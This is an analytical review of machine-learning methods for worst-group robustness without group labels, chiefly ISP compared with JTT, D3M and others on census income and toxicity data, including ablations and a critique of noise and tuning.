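No method can protect every possible group. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, point out that for any imperfect classifier, some division into groups makes worst-group accuracy zero, because one misclassified example can be put in a group of its own. A method without group labels must therefore make an assumption about what the relevant groups look like. JTT assumes that they consist of examples an ordinary model gets wrong, while ISP assumes that they consist of examples a model can't predict without having trained on them.

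SELF, a method from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), instead compares a fully trained network with an early-stopped version of it on held-out data. It requests labels only where the two disagree, sometimes for as few as 20 examples, and uses them to adjust the network's last layer. Neither version has trained on the held-out examples, so a wrong label on one of them can't affect which ones SELF selects, although it can still harm the adjustment.

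SELF reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, compared with 85.6% and 75.6% for JTT, but it still used group labels to choose among models. A simpler method, which used no group labels at all, retrained the last layer on class-balanced held-out data and reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, though only 73.7% on CelebA. Some of the benefit credited to finding hidden groups may therefore come from correcting for a rare class. That possibility matters for ISP's census task, where the tail groups all belong to the less common high-income class.

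D3M removes harmful examples instead of giving extra weight to scarce ones. It estimates how much each training example helps or hurts predictions on each validation group, gives more weight to the groups with higher losses, and deletes the examples whose overall effect is negative. On a task of telling young faces from old ones, D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%, compared with 61.0% for JTT. Jain and colleagues found many labelling errors among the kinds of image with the most harmful scores, so D3M can discard mislabelled examples that JTT would give extra weight. However, D3M needs much more computation than self-play because its estimates normally use 100 models, each trained on half the data.

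D3M needs group labels on the validation set, but a variant called Auto-D3M infers those groups. It looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on a different part of the training data from the rest. It reached 81.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 57.9% for ERM. On one of the four datasets, however, Jain and colleagues picked the relevant pattern by inspection. In their experiments JTT scored only 63.6% on Waterbirds, 23 points below its original result, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking these methods.

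Researchers have still not settled on a replacement for JTT's error set. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags Waterbirds images whose classification is fragile under small perturbations. It found 70.4% of the images in the two minority groups, and 36.6% of the images it flagged belonged to those groups. Figures from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues imply that JTT found about 49% of the minority images and that about 46% of the images it flagged were minority images. The newer method therefore finds more minority images but also raises more false alarms. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) is closer in approach to ISP, using model uncertainty to detect misleading correlations without group labels.

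In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise methods such as JTT and ISP that infer groups from a separate reference model, because those groups may not suit the final model. Their test gives this criticism limited support. Inferring groups from the model being trained gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 69.0% for a fixed reference model, but after they refitted the last layer on group-labelled data, the results were 90.3% and 90.6% respectively.

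Telling scarce examples from mislabelled ones also remains difficult. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating a model's probabilities helps noise detectors separate mislabelled examples from those of minority classes. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gets a cleaner separation with its method, GSR. After the researchers corrupted some training labels, GSR gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples a weight near zero, while most correctly labelled minority examples received more weight than majority examples. But GSR weights each training example by its effect on a carefully checked set with group labels, and ISP's estimator is designed to work without such labels.

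The strongest recent results also use such a set. ProME, which fits its last layer to group-labelled validation data, averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy over three benchmarks, against 83.9% for GSR, the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Methods that train without group labels commonly depend on them later too. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every method it compared by worst-group accuracy. ISP with estimated labels selects its data without group labels, but Liu and colleagues still need them to tune the reweighting of the final model, because they compare settings by worst-group accuracy.

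## What the experiments gained, and from what

ISP is meant to improve a final model by improving its training data. In the main experiments, however, many of the methods that Liu and colleagues compare differ both in which examples they select for labelling and in which examples they give extra weight when training the final model. A higher score can come from either difference. Ablations vary the two separately, and the results differ sharply between the two tasks.

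### Two tasks and eight rounds of selection

The census task uses 32,561 training records from a 1994 US survey. Liu and colleagues describe its tail groups in the main text as high earners who are female or non-white, but in the appendix as high earners who are female or Black. The toxicity task uses 405,130 comments from the Civil Comments platform. Its 16 tail groups combine eight identities (male, female, White, Black, LGBTQ, Muslim, Christian and other religion) with the labels toxic and non-toxic.

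Every run starts with a random labelled set, and the sampling model adds examples in eight rounds. The census runs start with 2,500 people and add 1,500 a round, ending with 45% of the data. The toxicity runs start with 50,000 comments and add 15,000 a round, ending with 170,000, or 42% of the data. The published results all come from the end of the eighth round, so they don't show whether ISP would reach a given accuracy with fewer labels.

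The sampling model ranks unlabelled examples by one of four signals. In the table, p_k(x) is the probability network k assigns to the positive label, r_k(x) is the probability it assigns to x being underrepresented, and v_k(x) is its Gaussian process variance. Averages are over the ten networks.

| Signal | Formula | Examples chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 × \|average of p_k(x) − 0.5\| | Lowest values |
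| Diversity | Variance of p_k(x) across the networks | Highest values |
| Predictive variance | Average of v_k(x) | Highest values |
| Predicted underrepresentation | Average of r_k(x) | Highest values |

Margin and diversity can select different examples. If all ten networks predict 0.5, the margin and the diversity are both 0, so only margin would select the example. If five predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9, the margin is still 0 but the diversity is 0.16, so either signal would select it.

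The final model is a single network with the same architecture as one member of the sampling ensemble. For census data this is a two-layer residual network with 128 hidden units, and for comments it is a small version of BERT. Its reweighted training minimises

(sum of losses on unmarked examples) + λ × (sum of losses on marked examples)

where an example is marked if its underrepresentation label exceeds a threshold t. Liu and colleagues try 20 thresholds, from 0.05 to 1, and 21 weights, from 1 to about 22,000. Each setting yields an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy, and the best of these pairs form the frontier.

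### The main comparison

Four of the methods use the true group labels of the labelled data. Random selects examples at random and uses the group labels only to reweight the final model. RWT trains the sampling model with extra weight on the tail groups, DRO trains it to minimise the worst group's loss, and ISP-Identity adds the second output head to it. The other three methods use no group labels in training. ERM and JTT reweight the final model by training error, and ISP-Gap reweights it by the generalization gap.

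Liu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy and combined accuracy, which is the mean of average and worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore twice the combined score minus the worst-group score, to within about 0.2 points because of rounding. The tables give percentages for the sampling signal that Liu and colleagues call the best on each task, which is predictive variance for census data and margin for comments.

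| Census income | Group labels | Tail sampling rate | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 47.5 | 83.3 | 65.9 | 74.6 |
| RWT | Yes | 79.7 | 78.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| DRO | Yes | 75.5 | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| ISP-Identity | Yes | 90.7 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| ERM | No | 79.1 | 81.4 | 65.8 | 73.6 |
| JTT | No | 83.9 | 80.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 |
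| ISP-Gap | No | 83.9 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |

| Toxicity detection | Group labels | Tail sampling rate | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 55.6 | 92.6 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| RWT | Yes | 85.7 | 93.6 | 48.2 | 70.9 |
| DRO | Yes | 84.1 | 91.4 | 50.6 | 71.0 |
| ISP-Identity | Yes | 90.5 | 93.2 | 50.6 | 71.9 |
| ERM | No | 85.2 | 93.1 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
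| JTT | No | 86.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 74.7 |
| ISP-Gap | No | 86.7 | 92.1 | 59.7 | 75.9 |

On both tasks, ISP has the highest combined accuracy among the methods with the same access to group labels. Without group labels, ISP-Gap beats JTT on the worst group by 5.8 points on census data and 2.6 on comments. With them, ISP-Identity beats RWT by only 1.3 points on the worst census group and ties with DRO on the worst comments group, though with higher average accuracy. In their ICLR abstract, Liu and colleagues claim that ISP "consistently" improves tail sampling and the final frontier. This is too strong for tail sampling, where ISP-Gap does no better than JTT on census data and only 0.1 points better on comments.

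On the census data, ISP-Gap raises worst-group accuracy by 9.4 points compared with random data and true group labels, but lowers average accuracy by 4.6 points. Combined accuracy counts both equally, so it rises by 2.4 points. The drop in average accuracy is unsurprising because every tail group consists of high earners. A model that predicts high incomes more readily will do better on these groups but will probably misclassify more low earners.

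However, each of these results is one point on a curve that plots average accuracy against accuracy on the worst group, and part of the 4.6-point loss comes from which points are compared. Liu and colleagues also plot the full curves for the census data, and ISP-Gap's "almost dominates" the one for random data. This means that at nearly every level of average accuracy, ISP-Gap does at least as well as random data on the worst group. A user who wanted to give up less average accuracy could choose a different setting. The researchers plot no such curves for toxicity.

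### Better data or better weights

The plotted frontiers still reflect changes in both the data and the weights. The ablation separates these effects by training final models on each dataset with each reweighting signal. This table gives the combined accuracies in per cent, again with data selected by predictive variance for the census task and by margin for comments.

| Reweighting signal | Census: random data | Census: ISP-Gap data | Census: ISP-Identity data | Toxicity: random data | Toxicity: ISP-Gap data | Toxicity: ISP-Identity data |
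|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Error | 70.6 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Gap | 69.2 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| True groups | 74.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 71.3 |

On census data, training on the examples that ISP-Gap selects gives scores 2.7 to 7.8 points higher than training on random ones, whichever reweighting signal is used. ISP-Gap data with gap reweighting scores 2.4 points higher than random data reweighted by true group labels, and the better data more than account for this gain. Switching the random data from true-group to gap reweighting lowers the score by 5.4 points, and then switching to ISP-Gap data raises it by 7.8. In the opposite order, switching the data raises the score by 3.2 points, and then switching the reweighting lowers it by 0.8.

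The toxicity results show the opposite pattern. Changing the weights first raises the score by 6.5 points, and then changing the data lowers it by 1.8. In the reverse order, the data change lowers the score by 0.6 points and the weight change raises it by 5.3. With gap reweighting, labelling comments at random gives a score of 77.6%, against 75.8% for labelling the comments ISP-Gap chooses. The main comparison omits this combination because its only random baseline uses true-group reweighting. The gap estimate is part of ISP and clearly useful on this task, but it helps by setting the comments' weights in the final model's training rather than by finding better comments to label.

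The ablation also suggests where ISP-Gap's lead over JTT comes from. With error reweighting, ISP-Gap's data score 75.0% on census and 74.4% on toxicity, while JTT's score 75.2% and 74.7%. If "error" means the same thing in both cases, as the paper's labels suggest, JTT's data are just as good, and ISP-Gap's lead of 1.8 and 1.2 points in combined accuracy comes from weighting the final model by the gap.

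About two fifths of ISP-Gap's gain over ERM on each task does come from the data it selects. With error reweighting, ERM's selections score 73.6% and 73.5%. ISP-Gap's selections add 1.4 and 0.9 points to those scores, out of total gains of 3.4 and 2.4. On toxicity, however, they still do worse than random data, which score 75.8% with the same reweighting.

A high tail sampling rate also doesn't guarantee a good final model. On the census task, ISP-Gap finds 80.3% of the tail-group examples with the margin signal, close to the 83.9% it finds with predictive variance. Yet without reweighting, the margin-selected data give a combined accuracy of 66.9%, below the 69.2% for random data. With gap reweighting, they reach 69.4%, compared with 77.0% for the variance-selected data. This may be because selecting for a small margin also picks people whose income is hard to predict no matter how many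 similar records the model has seen.

### Incomplete group labels in the toxicity data

In the main toxicity comparison, ISP-Gap beats ISP-Identity by 4 points of combined accuracy, although it has no group labels and finds fewer tail-group comments. Liu and colleagues attribute this to incomplete labels. Several raters judged whether each comment mentioned an identity, and a comment counts as part of a group only if its average rating exceeds 0.99, which in practice means all the raters agreed. Many comments that plausibly mention an identity are therefore unmarked.

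In an appendix they say that ISP-Gap probably selects difficult comments unrelated to identity instead of easy ones that mention it, so its data are less redundant. The ablation contradicts this, because models trained on ISP-Identity's data score higher than those trained on ISP-Gap's under all four reweighting conditions, and by 5.2 points under gap reweighting. ISP-Identity falls behind in the main comparison because its final model uses true-group reweighting, which does poorly on toxicity whichever data it is used with.

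Incomplete labels or the way the groups are defined could explain why that reweighting does poorly, though the experiments don't test either explanation. The tail groups include both toxic and non-toxic comments, and giving them all the same extra weight leaves the balance between the two unchanged within each identity. If the worst group consists of toxic comments about one religion, for example, non-toxic comments about that religion get the same extra weight. The gap can instead give more weight to whichever kind is harder for the networks.

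On random toxicity data, the generalization gap also beats error reweighting, by 1.8 points. A study by LaBonte and colleagues may help explain why. They found that worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments falls as training continues, contrary to the assumption behind JTT that networks learn the tail groups late. Their analysis suggests that selecting examples by disagreement between models can help even when this happens, and the generalization gap is a measure of disagreement.

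Liu and colleagues list imperfect group annotations and noisy task labels among the limitations of their work. They advise users to check the estimated underrepresentation labels carefully before relying on them.

### How much the sampling signal matters

To compare the signals, Liu and colleagues ran the selection process on the census task with three kinds of underrepresentation label. They left out the toxicity task because of the computing it required. The table gives percentage tail sampling rates; the rate for random selection is 47.5%.

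| Label for introspective training | Margin | Diversity | Predictive variance | Predicted underrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 78.0 | 32.4 | 77.1 | 67.1 |
| Gap | 80.3 | 27.6 | 83.9 | 70.8 |
| True groups | 87.3 | 33.0 | 90.7 | 96.7 |

With true group labels, selecting examples directly by the second head's predictions works best, finding 96.7% of the tail-group examples. With estimated labels, the same signal finds fewer than either margin or predictive variance, presumably because the head reproduces the errors in the labels it learned from. Liu and colleagues warn against using it without true labels. They don't report how well a final model performs when trained on the data that contain 96.7% of the tail.

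Selecting examples by diversity does worse than random selection with every kind of label. Since a small margin does pick out the tail-group examples, the networks probably all give them similar, middling probabilities. Differences between the networks' predictions would then be a poor way to find these examples, even though each network's predictions for them are uncertain.

The table has no row for a sampling model without the second head, but in the main comparison ERM with predictive variance, which lacks that head, finds 79.1% of the tail. Introspective training with error labels finds slightly less, 77.1%, so on this task the second head helps only if its labels are good enough. The effect of feature collapse is also limited here, because ordinary uncertainty sampling with ERM already provides 31.6 of the 36.4 points by which ISP-Gap improves on random selection.

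### Noise, tuning and replication

Liu and colleagues report no error bars and don't say how many times they repeated each experiment. Three toxicity results appear in both the main comparison and the ablation, with slightly different values. ISP-Identity leads random data by 1.1 points in one and 0.2 in the other, so its advantage on that task may be noise. The 81.0% for ISP-Identity data with gap reweighting also needs confirmation. It is 3.4 points above random data, but the two datasets are within a point of each other under the other three conditions.

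The 55.6% of tail-group comments reportedly found by random selection is also hard to explain. Random selection labels only 42% of all comments, so it should find about the same share of the tail. Chance would not produce such a difference with groups of any reasonable size. The baseline is therefore doubtful, though the toxicity sampling rates may still be comparable with one another.

The choice of frontier points may also have inflated the scores. The paper doesn't name a separate validation set for choosing thresholds and weights. If the same examples were used to select the best settings and to score them, lucky results would count as real gains, and a larger search would find more of them. Estimated labels allow up to 420 final models. True group labels are either 0 or 1, so every threshold below 1 marks the same examples, which leaves only 21 distinct settings. The larger search could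 favour ISP-Gap over the methods that use true labels. Comparisons between datasets under the same reweighting signal are safer because the search is the same size for each.

Even with a clean validation set, small differences in worst-group accuracy would be uncertain. If the worst group had 400 test comments, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, nearly as large as ISP-Gap's lead over JTT on toxicity.

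Both tasks use small networks. Liu and colleagues tried census models with up to six layers and 1,024 hidden units and saw no significant improvement, but they report no comparable test with a larger language model.

No other group seems to have published a replication of ISP. The closest independent support is for ordinary uncertainty sampling. Tifrea, Hill and Yang report in *Improving class and group imbalanced classification with uncertainty-based active learning* that, under severe imbalance, uncertainty sampling achieves higher worst-group accuracy than methods designed to raise that accuracy, including reweighting. This agrees with the census results, where most of the improvement in tail sampling came without introspective training.
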